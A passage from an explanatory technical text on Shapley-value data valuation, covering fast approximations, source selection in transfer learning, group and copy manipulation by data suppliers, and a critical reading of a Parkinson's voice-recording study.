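In the three-patient example, the best-fitting numbers are indeed 0.233, 0.233 and 0.033. They don't fit well, since A's and C's values add up to 0.267 while their joint utility is 0.5, but no other three numbers with the right total fit better.

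The second step still requires many trained models. One shortcut stops each training run after a few passes over the data. Another divides the instances into groups and, when valuing the members of one group, treats each other group as a single player. With 100 instances in ten groups of ten, this leaves 19 players and about 524,000 coalitions instead of 2¹⁰⁰. A coarser version always treats each group as a single player.

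Sun and colleagues report results 2.5 to 13.1 times as good as those of other methods on a measure they devised, and say that the shortcuts make training the explainer over 100 times faster. Yang, Chen and colleagues, who developed a rival method, later found in *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) that the explainer produced values in under a second, but that the rank correlation of these values with those from extensive sampling was only 0.03 to 0.52 on five kinds of model.

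### Updating the values when something changes

The explainer has a fixed number of outputs, so adding a training instance requires retraining it. Yang and colleagues' own method, D-Shap, handles both new test cases and new training data. It keeps the whole grid of values, with one column per test case, and updates only the parts that the new data affects.

D-Shap builds on the support sets of *Local Shapley*, the small groups of training instances that can noticeably affect a prediction. For a new test case, it takes a weighted average of the columns for existing cases that the model handles similarly. If all those cases are within distance ε of the new one, each value is wrong by at most 2Lε, where L limits how quickly a model's score can change with distance. For a new training instance, D-Shap recalculates only the columns whose support sets change.

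The first grid needs no separate test data because D-Shap uses each training instance as a test case for models trained without it. D-Shap trains only one model per coalition and tests it on every training instance outside that coalition. Local Shapley also trains each coalition's model once and reuses it.

Yang and colleagues compared the updated values with values from extensive sampling. They left out values below 0.001, where sampling noise dominates:

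| Model | Rank correlation, new test case | Fast-DataShapley on the same test | Rank correlation, new training instance | Time per new training instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 59 seconds |
| Decision tree | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 75 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 93 seconds |
| Image-recognition network | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 6.5 minutes |
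| Graph neural network | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 4 minutes |

D-Shap took less than five milliseconds to value the data for a new test case, after spending between two and a half and 90 minutes building the first grid. Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley took between 27 minutes and 36 hours, and was clearly more accurate only on the graph network, where its rank correlation was 0.79. D-Shap therefore makes most sense for someone who expects many new test cases.

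As with *Local Shapley*, the definition of similarity has to fit the model. When Yang and colleagues matched test cases by their features instead of by how the model processes them, the rank correlation on the graph network fell from 0.53 to zero.

### Carrying values from a cheap model to an expensive one

Another option is to compute the values with a model that trains quickly and use them for one that doesn't. The nearest-neighbour stand-ins do this with one kind of fast model. Schoch, Xu and Ji tested the idea more generally in 2022 with CS-Shapley, a method for classifiers. Its utility separates a model's accuracy on an instance's own class from its accuracy on the other classes, and multiplies the first by e raised to the power of the second. An instance gets most of its credit for helping its own class, and loses some if it harms the others. They computed values with one classifier,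 used them to choose which instances to remove from another's training set, and concluded that the values carried over between classifiers.

Schoch, Mishra and Ji applied this to language models in 2023 with TS-DShapley. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a task, and repeating it for thousands of coalitions would take too much computation. TS-DShapley instead passes each instance through the language model once, trains a simple classifier on the resulting representations, and uses that classifier to estimate the values. To save more time, it values instances within random subsets of the data and combines the results. They then fine-tuned the full model without the lowest-valued instances. On standard language-understanding tasks with models from the BERT family, removing these instances worked better than other ways of selecting data, and could beat fine-tuning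 on the full dataset.

These results are hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' finding that changing only the optimizer left almost no correlation between two sets of values. One possible explanation is that the same mislabelled or garbled instances can harm both models, which is enough for choosing data to remove, even if the thousands of ordinary instances rank differently for each model.

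Reusing one model's data values for another model is different from transfer learning, which reuses data from one setting in another. A team could combine the two, for example by computing values with a fast model and using them to choose which source patients' recordings should train a slower one. The team would have to evaluate both models on the target patient's own validation recordings, because a source patient who helps with one target may be useless for another.

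## Valuing whole source datasets in transfer learning

Data Shapley works the same way in transfer learning, except that it values source data by its contribution to the model's performance on the target. An unusual source instance can get a high value if it resembles the target's cases, and a correctly labelled one can get a negative value if it worsens the model's predictions for those cases.

### Dropping and reweighting source instances

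Ghorbani and Zou's skin-lesion experiment was one of five, each with a different pair of datasets. In all five, they removed the source instances with negative values and trained a new model on the rest, weighting each instance's loss in proportion to its value.

For two of the pairs, they reported only that accuracy improved. In *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) published the missing figures and compared Data Shapley with their own method, DVRL. DVRL trains a second neural network, which gives each source instance a probability of being used to train the main model. If the main model then does better than its recent average on the target's validation data, DVRL adjusts the second network to make similar selections more likely. The final probabilities are the data values.

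| Source data | Target data | All source data, equal weights | Data Shapley | DVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images of skin lesions | Expert images | 29.6% | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | USPS digits, from a different collection | 30.8% | 39.1% | 47.2% |
| Emails, spam or genuine | Text messages | 68.4% | 86.4% | 90.3% |
| Face photographs, mostly of men | Photographs balanced by sex and skin colour | 84.1% | 91.5% | not tested |
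| Notes from a university veterinary clinic | Notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% | not tested |

The photographs give the clearest idea of what the values reflected. The task was to classify people by gender, and only 21% of the source photographs were of women. All the photographs with negative values were of men, and the most valuable fifth were of women. Simply giving women's photographs more weight might have produced some of the same improvement, but the experiment didn't test this.

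DVRL beat Data Shapley by four to eight percentage points on all three shared tasks. Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to learning the values and the model together, whereas Data Shapley computes the values first and then uses them to train a model. DVRL was also faster. It valued 50,000 photographs in less than 12 hours with a fairly deep network, while Data Shapley took more than a week on simpler images with a much smaller network. However, DVRL's probabilities aren't shares of an improvement, so they would be a poor basis for dividing a payment.

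These comparisons show that choosing among the source data is better than using all of it, but they don't show that borrowing data was worthwhile. The target's validation examples have labels, so a team could have trained on some of them instead. Yoon and colleagues' sales forecasting experiment, which used data from four types of store, allows a comparison between borrowing data and training only on the target's own. For one store type, a model trained on all four had an error of 20.0%, and DVRL's weights lowered this to 14.2%. But a model trained only on that type's own data, with no weighting, had an error of 8.8%. Training only on a store type's own data also beat DVRL for every other type and for both kinds of model they tried, so by the definition of the negative transfer gap, the borrowed data still did harm after reweighting. However, these stores had plenty of their own data, and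 borrowing helps least in that situation.

### Languages and domains as players

A team that needs labelled text for a neglected language usually has to decide which other languages to borrow from, so it needs a value for each language rather than each sentence. If each source language is one player, one ordering of 30 languages requires training only 30 models. But Parvez and Chang found that even this was too slow. They estimated that truncated Monte Carlo Shapley would take more than 200 hours to value 30 source languages for one target using multilingual BERT, an early language model that handles many languages.

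The SEAL-Shap method estimates the same kind of values with less computation. It is designed for zero-shot transfer, in which the model trains only on the sources and is scored on the target's labelled text.

Training on a random sample of each source reduces computation the most. Parvez and Chang found that 20–30% of a reasonably large source was enough to give representative differences between coalitions. SEAL-Shap draws a new sample whenever it trains on a new coalition, so over many orderings of the sources it uses much more of each source than any one model is trained on. On three datasets, the resulting values ranked the sources almost the same way as truncated Monte Carlo Shapley did with much larger samples.

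A second change deals with the first step of each order. Suppose an untrained model labels 5% of words correctly, and training on any one language raises this to 70%. The first language in each order then gets a credit of 65 percentage points, while later ones typically get a point or less. In 30 random orders of 30 languages, about 11 languages would never come first. A language that came first twice would gain 2 × 65/30 = 4.3 points from those two orders, which could easily exceed every real difference between the languages.

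SEAL-Shap therefore replaces the untrained model's score with a higher baseline, ρ, such as half the score of a model trained on all the sources. Apart from any effect on truncation, this lowers every source's exact value by the same amount:

(ρ − v(∅)) / m

where m is the number of sources. The ranking stays the same and the estimates become less noisy, but zero no longer separates helpful sources from harmful ones. Parvez and Chang instead try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on the target's validation data. If no threshold beats using all the sources, they keep them all.

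SEAL-Shap also stores the score of every coalition it has tried. If one order begins with French then German and another with German then French, both reach the same coalition after two steps, and the second can reuse the first one's score. Finally, a model trained only on the sources can be scored on several targets, so the same training runs can provide values for all of them.

Parvez and Chang timed these changes on two tasks. The first, with eight source domains, was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The second was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on.

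| Method | Sentence task, 8 source domains | Tagging, 30 source languages |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley | 300 hours (extrapolated) | 210 hours (extrapolated) |
| With stored scores | 101 hours | 180 hours (extrapolated) |
| With stored scores and samples | 18 hours | 25 hours |
| With several targets at once | 5 hours | 3.5 hours |

The last row covers three targets for the sentence task and 31 for tagging. Its figures must be hours per target, since scoring extra targets can't shorten the total. Storing scores helped much more with eight sources than with 30 because eight sources have only 255 non-empty coalitions, which soon repeat, while 30 have more than a billion. Both starting figures are extrapolations, so the overall speed-ups of about 60 times are rough estimates.

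### Small gains from choosing sources

In the main test, Parvez and Chang used each of 31 languages in turn as the target, with the other 30 as sources. They reduced the sources to similar sizes so that a language wouldn't get a high value just for having more text. SEAL-Shap dropped at least one source for 20 of the targets. For these targets, they report an average accuracy of 83.66% with the remaining sources, compared with 82.98% with all the sources and 83.15% with the same number of sources chosen by how well each did alone.

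Those averages are too low because they come from adding up 20 results and dividing by 21. The correct figures are 87.84%, 87.13% and 87.33%. Over all 31 targets, including the 11 for which SEAL-Shap kept every source, its average was 87.62%, compared with 87.17% for using all the sources.

English accounts for about two-fifths of the total improvement. SEAL-Shap kept only nine source languages for English, and accuracy rose from 82.71% to 88.55%. Nine sources chosen at random gave 86.32%, so more than half of that rise came from using fewer sources, regardless of which ones. For the other 19 targets, SEAL-Shap kept between 25 and 29 of the 30 sources, and the average improvement was 0.44 percentage points. The improvement over using all the sources was statistically significant for nine targets, including English.

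The results on the other tasks were similar. The table includes only targets for which Parvez and Chang report a separate selection result, and each alternative uses as many sources as SEAL-Shap kept:

| Task | Targets | All sources | Random sources | Best sources when used alone | SEAL-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, across languages | 20 | 87.13% | 87.21% | 87.33% | 87.84% |
| Sentence task, across languages | 8 | 67.56% | 67.77% | 67.26% | 68.07% |
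| Tagging, across domains | 6 | 96.10% | 94.78% | 96.20% | 96.20% |
| Sentence task, across domains | 4 | 75.45% | 75.13% | 75.72% | 76.66% |
| Positive or negative reviews, across domains | 5 | 87.5% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

SEAL-Shap had the highest average or tied for it every time, but using all the sources always gave a close result. In the fourth row, all of SEAL-Shap's advantage over the best single sources came from one target, where accuracy rose from 51% to 55% on a question with two possible answers.

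Choosing sources that work well together matters more when the team can use only a few. With a limit of three, Parvez and Chang found that adding the second and third sources ranked by solo performance sometimes lowered accuracy, while adding the sources SEAL-Shap chose kept improving it. The same problem arose with A and B in the patient example.

### What makes a source valuable

The values roughly followed language families. When the target was English, Germanic and Romance languages had the highest values, and values tended to be lower for languages whose word order was less like that of English. When the target was Hindi, this trend was generally reversed. The other languages had almost the same values when the target was Russian as when it was Serbian, a close relative. Parvez and Chang suggest that a team with no labelled text in its target language could therefore compute the values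 with a closely related language as the target instead.

Language similarity doesn't fully explain the values, though. In the sentence task, Chinese had a higher value than other sources for both English and French. The data for that task had been machine-translated from English, and Parvez and Chang suggest that Chinese did well because its translation was better than the others. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the values here as a measure of how similar the languages are.

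The values also depend on the model, even when each player is a whole centre's data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from their 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer, using three kinds of model. The average rank correlation between the centres' values was 0.52 for logistic regression and random forests, but 0.32 for logistic regression and nearest neighbours. For one cancer, the correlation between logistic regression and nearest neighbours was −0.17.

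For targets with no labelled text at all, Parvez and Chang train a ranker, a model that puts sources in order. The steps are:

1. Treat one of the source languages as the target and compute the SEAL-Shap values of the others.
2. Record features of each remaining source that don't require labelled target text, such as its linguistic distance from the target and how many words they share.
3. Repeat this with every source language as the target.
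4. Train the ranker to predict the values from the features, and apply it to the real target.

The three sources that SEAL-Shap's ranker chose did about as well as the three that SEAL-Shap itself chose using labelled target data. The ranker also did better than a ranker trained on each source's solo performance. But when the solo-performance ranker used all the data instead of samples, SEAL-Shap's ranker did better on ten target languages and worse on eight, mostly by small margins.

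### Optimising the mix directly

These experiments date from 2021, and newer models and methods have since surpassed both BERT and the ways of choosing data for language models. Researchers have also turned to somewhat different questions about the sources. *A Data Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, 2023) measures how predictions on the target change when training leaves out whole classes of the source dataset, such as all the pictures of one kind of animal. This helps explain what a model has transferred, without requiring the effects to add up to a total.

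*Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) goes further and treats the mix of sources as the thing to be calculated. A source's Shapley value may show that it tends to help, but not how many of its instances to use or how heavily to weight them. The 2026 framework chooses both together. Its aim is to minimise the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's true distribution P and the distribution Q that the model learns:

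D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, and q(x) is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If half of a clinic's patients have severe symptoms but the model puts the proportion at 80%, it is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22

Extra source data make the learned distribution less noisy, but data from a source unlike the target also bias it. The framework estimates the noise from the known behaviour of statistical estimates in large samples, so it could be less reliable for a target with very few examples.

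Optimising the mix of sources is more direct for a team that only wants the most accurate model, because the sources with the highest Shapley values don't always make the best combination. Shapley values are more useful when the team also wants to know how much each source contributed, though the values depend on what counts as a source.

### Splitting and merging groups

Suppose one clinic supplied the recordings of both A and B, and the research team treats the clinic as a single player. That leaves two players, the clinic and C, and two possible orders. The clinic's data lower the error by 0.4 points if they are added first and by 0.6 if they are added after C's, so the clinic's value is 0.5. C's data raise the error by 0.1 if they are added first and lower it by 0.1 if they are added second, so C's value is zero. When A and B were separate players, their values added up to 0.467 and C's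 was 0.033. Merging A and B therefore shifts C's 0.033 to the clinic, even though the recordings are the same.

With ordinary redundant data, an owner usually receives a higher total value by splitting its dataset into parts that are valued separately. In a hypothetical example, clinic X owns two of three interchangeable batches of recordings and clinic Y owns the other. The first batch added lowers the error by 0.36 points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.03.

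| How X's data enter | X's total | Y's value |
|---|---|---|
| As one player | 0.285 | 0.195 |
| As two players | 0.320 | 0.160 |

X arrives first in half of the orders when it counts as one player, but when it counts as two, one of its batches arrives first in two-thirds of them. Because the first batch to arrive earns most of the credit, X could raise its payment at Y's expense by registering a subsidiary and assigning it one of the batches.

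Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that it pays on average if the data all come from the same population and

Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0

where Ū(s) is the average utility of s random instances. In practice, this usually means that each extra instance helps less than the one before, and that the decline itself slows down. Many learning algorithms behave roughly this way. In the example of the two clinics, the left-hand side is 0.48 − 1.35 + 1.08 = 0.21, and X gains exactly a sixth of that, 0.035. Sources in transfer learning come from different populations, so the proof doesn't cover them, and the first clinic would have lost credit by splitting.

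### Faithful Group Shapley

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose valuing a group by the sum of its individual instances' Shapley values. They supplement the usual axioms with a faithfulness condition, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the rest of the data is divided. They also restate the null-player and symmetry axioms in terms of the instances inside each group.

The sum of the instance values is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions. If one group is kept together and all other data is split into single instances, faithfulness requires each of those instances to have its ordinary Shapley value, the value it has when all the data is split. By efficiency, the group gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its own members' Shapley values. Splitting a group can't raise its total, because the values of all other data stay fixed.

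Valuing every instance separately and adding up the results would take a great deal of computation and could add up the errors too. Lee and colleagues estimate the total directly. Suppose a group supplies s₀ of the n instances. Its value is

(s₀/n) × [v(N) − v(∅)] + ΣT(s)

The first term is the group's share by size, so a hospital with 300 of 1,000 records starts with 30% of the improvement. The second term adjusts this for quality, with one correction T(s) for each coalition size s from 1 to n − 1. For small coalitions, the algorithm estimates the correction by comparing coalitions with different numbers of the group's instances. For larger ones, it draws a coalition with a typical share of the group's data, adds one more instance from the group, and scores the model. It then swaps that instance for one from outside the group and scores the model again. The correction is approximately

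T(s) ≈ [n/(n − 1)] × (s₀/n) × (1 − s₀/n) × average difference between the two scores

For a group that makes up a fixed proportion of the data, the number of trainings needed grows only slightly faster than n, whereas it would grow roughly with n² if separate estimates were added up. In artificial games with 64 to 256 players, where Lee and colleagues knew the exact answers, their algorithm was more accurate overall than seven alternatives given the same number of evaluations.

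They tested the effect of splitting on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they trained further on 30 logos from each of four brands. The utility was how likely the model was to generate a given set of logos. With each company as one player, splitting Google's and Sprite's logos into sets of 20 and 10 each raised both companies' shares. Both got more credit than Vodafone even for images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo. With Faithful Group Shapley, splitting hardly changed the shares.

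The choice of groups can affect the results even when nobody is trying to cheat. Lee and colleagues divided 442 people with diabetes by sex, age and body mass index in seven ways, valued the groups, and added up the values for each age band. When they treated each group as a single player, the young, middle-aged and old bands each had the highest total under at least one division, whereas under the faithful version the young band always did. When Ghorbani and Zou valued their 146 groups of hospital patients, older patients had higher values than younger ones and racial minorities had lower values. Those patterns may also depend partly on how they defined the groups.

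The drawback for transfer learning is that the instances become players again. Thirty languages with 3,300 sentences each make 99,000 instances, and the algorithm trains at least two models for nearly every coalition size, or about 200,000 in total. SEAL-Shap was practical because it avoided this. Large models also learn nothing useful from a handful of sentences, so their scores on small coalitions mean little. Lee and colleagues suggest padding these coalitions with uninformative data, such as real inputs with shuffled labels, until they reach a workable size.

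A team choosing sources for its own use can reasonably keep whole languages as players, as long as it remembers that dividing the languages differently would change the values. A market that pays its suppliers has a stronger reason to use the faithful version, but it would still need another defence against suppliers who copy other people's data, which Lee and colleagues describe as an open problem.

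### Putting originals before copies

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Data Value* that a data broker who duplicates an entire dataset receives half of the total value under the symmetry axiom, as long as the duplication leaves the trained model unchanged. Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, puts the data into ordered groups, such as originals first and copies second, and averages marginal contributions only over the orderings that respect this sequence.

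Within each group, the calculation is an ordinary Shapley value with a different starting point. If U is all the data from earlier groups, the utility of a coalition S within the current group is

w(S) = v(U ∪ S) − v(U)

The values in each group therefore add up to the improvement that the group makes to a model already trained on everything before it.

In the patient example, suppose again that B's recordings are copies of A's. A and C form the first group and B forms the second:

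| Source patient | Data Shapley | Asymmetric Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.233 | 0.5 |
| B (copy) | 0.233 | 0 |
| C | 0.033 | 0 |

A and C now have the values they would have had if B had not taken part. One of the paper's axioms, as printed, would give zero to the original instead of the copy, but the paper's formula and its result on group totals both give the values in the table.

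Zheng and colleagues simulated a broker who copied handwritten digits once and then twice. The original contributors' share of the credit shrank with each copy under ordinary Data Shapley but stayed almost the same under the asymmetric version. The broker still got a little credit under the asymmetric version because duplicates slightly changed the nearest-neighbour classifier's votes. A broker who adds something new, such as useful rotated versions of the images, gets credit for the extra improvement.

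Somebody has to decide which data are original, because the method can't detect copying. If B persuaded the team that A was the copier, B would get the 0.5 and A would get nothing. Under ordinary Data Shapley, the same lie would gain B nothing. The asymmetric version is therefore better when reliable records show where the data came from, but riskier without them. Zheng and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong sequence to future work.

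### Training in stages

The same idea applies to models trained in stages, with each stage treated as a group. The analyst starts from the model at the beginning of a stage and compares what different coalitions of that stage's data would add. The analyst doesn't need to repeat earlier stages, which may be impossible if another company trained the original model.

One test used federated learning, in which contributors train on their own devices and send only changes to the model to a central server. Half of the 30 contributors had mostly wrong labels. Choosing the three or four most valuable of the six contributors in each round gave higher accuracy than choosing at random or by leave-one-out. In another test, a company bought one of three datasets in each of 30 rounds to train a language model to predict product ratings. Between 30% and 90% of each dataset was unreliable. On four language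 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, choosing by the asymmetric value led to cleaner purchased data and lower prediction errors than choosing by leave-one-out or at random. With only three datasets per round, computing the exact values required evaluating eight coalitions.

As with in-run values, two hospitals that supply identical records at different times can get different credit. This is reasonable when a company is deciding what to buy next, but harder to defend as a way of paying hospitals that had no say in when the company used their data.

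In transfer learning, the order in which the data are used determines whether the target or the sources get credit for improvements that either could provide. The patient example puts the target first, because every coalition is added to the target's own recordings. The source patients therefore share only the 0.5-point improvement that the target's recordings couldn't provide. If the team instead trained a model on the source patients and then adapted it to the target, the sources would come first and get credit for everything the model learned from them, including anything it could have learned from the target's recordings.

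## Valuing source patients and their recordings in a Parkinson's study

Xue and colleagues tried something close to the patient example on a public dataset of 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, about 140 each. On the same day every week for six months, each person recorded a long "ah" six times, four at a comfortable volume and two at double the loudness. The team that collected the data described each recording with 16 numbers, such as how much the pitch and loudness wavered. The task is to predict a patient's score on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale from these numbers. The motor part of the scale runs from 0 to 108 and the total from 0 to 176, with higher scores for more severe symptoms.

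The method, patient-specific game-based transfer (PSGT), builds a separate model for each patient. Each of the 42 takes a turn as the target, and the other 41 are the source subjects. A random split puts about 84 of the target's recordings in the training set, 28 in the validation set and 28 in the test set. All the models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For each target, the steps are:

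1. Train a forest on each source patient's recordings alone, and use it to predict the target's validation scores. Keep the five source patients whose forests have the lowest mean absolute error.
2. Compute the Shapley values of these five patients.
3. Convert the values into quotas, which set how many recordings to take from each patient.
4. Value the individual recordings within each patient's set, and take the best ones up to the quota.
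5. Remove any recordings with positive values, and cap the number that remain.
6. Add these recordings to the target's training set, train the final forest, and test it.

The first step takes little computation, because the same 42 forests work for every target. It also makes exact Shapley values feasible by reducing the number of players from 41 to five, which cuts the number of coalitions from about 2.2 trillion to 32. However, the first step scores each patient alone, so it would discard someone like patient C, whose recordings help only in combination with other people's.

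The utility in the second step is the prediction error itself, so lower values are better. If a patient has a value of −0.3, adding their recordings to a coalition lowers the error by 0.3 points on average. The equations don't show whether every coalition also includes the target's own training recordings. If coalitions don't include them, there is no model for the empty coalition, and somebody has to choose an error for it.

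Xue and colleagues base a lot of decisions on a validation set of only 28 recordings. They use it to choose the source patients, value them, rank their recordings and tune the settings.

### From values to quotas

The quota formula first converts each value φᵢ into a positive weight, using a function that falls smoothly from 1 for very negative values to 0 for very positive ones:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^φᵢ)

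Each patient's quota is then their share of the total weight, multiplied by the number of recordings they have. Suppose the five patients have 140 recordings each:

| Shapley value | Weight | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.574 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.525 | 29 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 0.426 | 24 |

The best patient in the table lowers the error by 0.3 points and the worst raises it by 0.3 points, but the worst supplies three-quarters as many recordings as the best. Taking 28 recordings from each patient, without using the Shapley values, would give almost the same training set.

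A patient who lowers the error always has a weight between 0.5 and 1, so no helpful patient can have twice the quota of another, however different their values are. Harmful patients also always have some weight. The quotas depend on the units of the severity scores. If the team divided all the scores by 100, the values would shrink to between −0.003 and 0.003 and every quota would round to 28.

The cap in the fifth step can remove what differences there are between the patients' quotas. It is a fifth of the target's number of recordings when predicting the motor score and a sixth when predicting the total score, or 28 and 23 for a target with 140 recordings. The paper describes the cap in one place as a limit on all the borrowed recordings together and in another as a limit for each source patient. If each patient had a limit of 23, all five quotas in the table would exceed it, so every patient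 would supply 23 recordings and the Shapley values would make no difference. If all five patients shared a limit of 28, dividing it in the same proportions would give five or six recordings each.

### The "simplified" value for recordings

Ranking the recordings is a much larger problem than valuing five patients, because 140 recordings form 2¹⁴⁰ coalitions. Xue and colleagues use what they call the simplified Shapley value. It comes from *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising* (Zhao, Mahboobi and Bagheri, 2018), which uses it to divide a campaign's revenue among channels such as search engines and video sites.

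In the advertising version, the channels are the players, and R(T) is the revenue from customers who visited every channel in the group T and no others before buying. If a campaign could use only the channels in S, its utility would be the sum of R(T) over all the groups T inside S. The Shapley value of channel i is then

φᵢ = Σ R(S ∪ {i}) / (|S| + 1)

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. If a customer visits a search engine and a video site and then spends $60, each channel gets $30. This is the same equal split of group weights as in the proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms, with R(T) as the weight of group T.

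The formula is exact and easy to use in advertising because the sales records already contain every R(T). Zhao and colleagues report that it cut the computing time for an 18-channel campaign from 17 hours to about two minutes.

Xue and colleagues keep the formula but replace R(T) with the error of a forest trained on the recordings in T. The formula no longer works with this change, because R(T) covers only what the whole group adds beyond its smaller subgroups, whereas a forest's error reflects the full effect of its training data. Suppose a source patient has two recordings, and a forest trained only on the target's data has an error of 2.0. Adding the first recording lowers the error to 1.5, and adding the second never changes the error.

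| Recording | Ordinary Shapley value | Simplified value as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | −0.5 | 1.5 + 1.5/2 = 2.25 |
| Useless | 0 | 2.0 + 1.5/2 = 2.75 |

The useless recording should get zero but gets 2.75. The printed values add up to 5.0, although the two recordings together change the error by only −0.5.

The printed formula also conflicts with the rest of the method. It adds up mean absolute errors, which are never negative, so the values can't be negative either. Yet the fifth step removes every recording with a positive value. Anyone who followed the paper literally would discard practically all the borrowed recordings and train the final forest on the target's data alone. The program that produced the results presumably did something else.

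The ranking of the recordings may still be reasonable. When comparing recordings i and j, the coalitions that contain both cancel out, leaving

Σ [error(S ∪ {i}) − error(S ∪ {j})] / (|S| + 1)

where S now leaves out both. If i is at least as good as j in every coalition, it never ranks lower. In less clear cases, the ranking can differ from the Shapley ranking because the formula doesn't give every coalition size the same total weight. With 140 recordings, the simplified formula puts about 95% of the weight on training sets with 58 to 81 of them, and almost none on the small ones where a single recording makes the most difference.

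The formula also doesn't make the computation feasible. Xue and colleagues say that it requires evaluating each coalition at most once per recording, but there are still about 10⁴² coalitions for every source patient, and each requires a new forest. Even at a billion forests per second, that would take more than 10²⁵ years. They must have used a sample of coalitions or some other shortcut, which their preprint doesn't describe. They published the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2024.

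Even correct values would miss some of the redundancy between patients, because the method values each recording only against others from the same patient. If two source patients have very similar voices, it can choose nearly the same recordings from both.

### How accurate were the predictions?

PSGT had the lowest average error of the 11 methods in the comparison. The table gives the mean absolute error for five of them, with the standard deviation across patients:

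| Method | Motor score | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.27 ± 1.41 | 2.65 ± 1.52 |
| TrAdaBoost, which reweights source instances during training | 2.01 ± 1.05 | 2.45 ± 1.27 |
| All recordings from the five chosen patients | 1.70 ± 0.90 | 2.10 ± 1.08 |
| Gaussian process with automatic feature selection | 1.65 ± 0.98 | 2.02 ± 1.03 |
| PSGT | 1.59 ± 0.88 | 1.98 ± 0.91 |

The Gaussian process was the best method that didn't select or reweight source data. PSGT beat it by 0.06 points on the motor scale, while errors typically varied by about 0.9 points from patient to patient. PSGT could still have done slightly better for most patients. Every method predicted scores for the same patients, so a paired test could check this, but Xue and colleagues don't report one.

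The paper reports volatility, the average size of the errors after subtracting each patient's mean error. It measures how well a model follows changes in a patient's score, regardless of whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. For the motor score, PSGT's volatility was 1.56 and the Gaussian process's was 1.57, so the two followed changes about equally well. PSGT had a clearer advantage for the total score, at 1.94 compared with 2.13.

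The comparison has no model trained on the target's recordings alone. Xue and colleagues attribute the ordinary random forest's poor results to its use of every source patient's data without selection. The Gaussian process didn't filter the source patients either. The results therefore show that choosing recordings carefully works better than using everyone's, but not whether using source patients' recordings was better than using none. Calculating the negative transfer gap would require the error of a target-only model.

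That baseline might have done well here, because the target's training and validation sets together contain about 112 labelled recordings, or nearly five months' worth. The method was motivated by a very different situation, in which a patient has only just started recording.

### Interpolated scores and a random split

The severity scores make the task easier than it looks. The patients had clinical assessments only at the start, after three months and after six months. Scores for all other dates are linearly interpolated between these assessments, so recordings from the same day have nearly the same score.

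The random split then scatters each day's recordings across the training, validation and test sets. With six recordings per day, there is about a 99% chance that a test recording has at least one of the other five from its day in the training set. A forest could do well by recognising the day, perhaps from background noise or a cold, without learning how the voice changes as the disease progresses.

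A model might match PSGT's average error of 1.59 without using the voice recordings at all. If a patient's motor score rises steadily from 20 to 26 over the six months, always predicting 23 gives a mean absolute error of 1.5. The paper doesn't include this kind of simple baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the recordings contribute to PSGT's accuracy.

The split probably favours all the methods that train on the target's data, so it doesn't by itself explain PSGT's lead. But it may distort the values of the source patients. When the target's own training recordings come from the same days as the validation recordings, other patients' data have little to add. Training on the first few months and testing on the later ones would better match how a patient would use the system, and might make the source data look more useful or more harmful.

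### What the Shapley values added

The only ablation tests PSGT without its recording-selection step, adding every recording from the five chosen patients instead. Selecting recordings lowered the average error from 1.70 to 1.59 for the motor score and from 2.10 to 1.98 for the total score, about 6% in both cases.

This comparison changes both the amount of borrowed data and the way of choosing it. Without selection, the final forest trains on about 700 borrowed recordings and 84 of the target's own. With a cap of 28, the target's recordings make up three-quarters of the training set. Borrowing less could explain the improvement, as it explained more than half of the gain for English in Parvez and Chang's experiment. Xue and colleagues needed a control with the same number of recordings drawn at random from the same five patients. They also don't test equal quotas, so there is no evidence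 that the patients' Shapley values improved the predictions.

Xue and colleagues also present the values as explanations of the model, and discuss two target patients. For one target, patient 8, the severity scores of the five source patients changed over time in much the same way as the target's, and the five had nearly equal shares. Xue and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that the values make the model more interpretable. But the quota formula gives nearly equal shares whenever the values differ only modestly, so source patients who had little in common with the target could also have nearly equal shares.

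For patient 2, two source patients had large shares and the other three had very small ones. Xue and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains few people whose disease resembles patient 2's, which is plausible but untested. If the larger shares were five times the smaller ones, the formula implies that each patient with a small share raised the error by at least 1.4 points on average. In that case it would make more sense to leave those three out than to give them small quotas. However, the method always keeps five source patients, which Xue and colleagues list as one of its limitations.

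### Choosing source people by similarity

Researchers working on brain–computer interfaces have tried to choose source subjects without scoring coalitions. They measure how similar each source subject's brain signals are to the new user's, which takes one comparison per source subject. Speed matters because the new user has to sit through a calibration session before the interface works.

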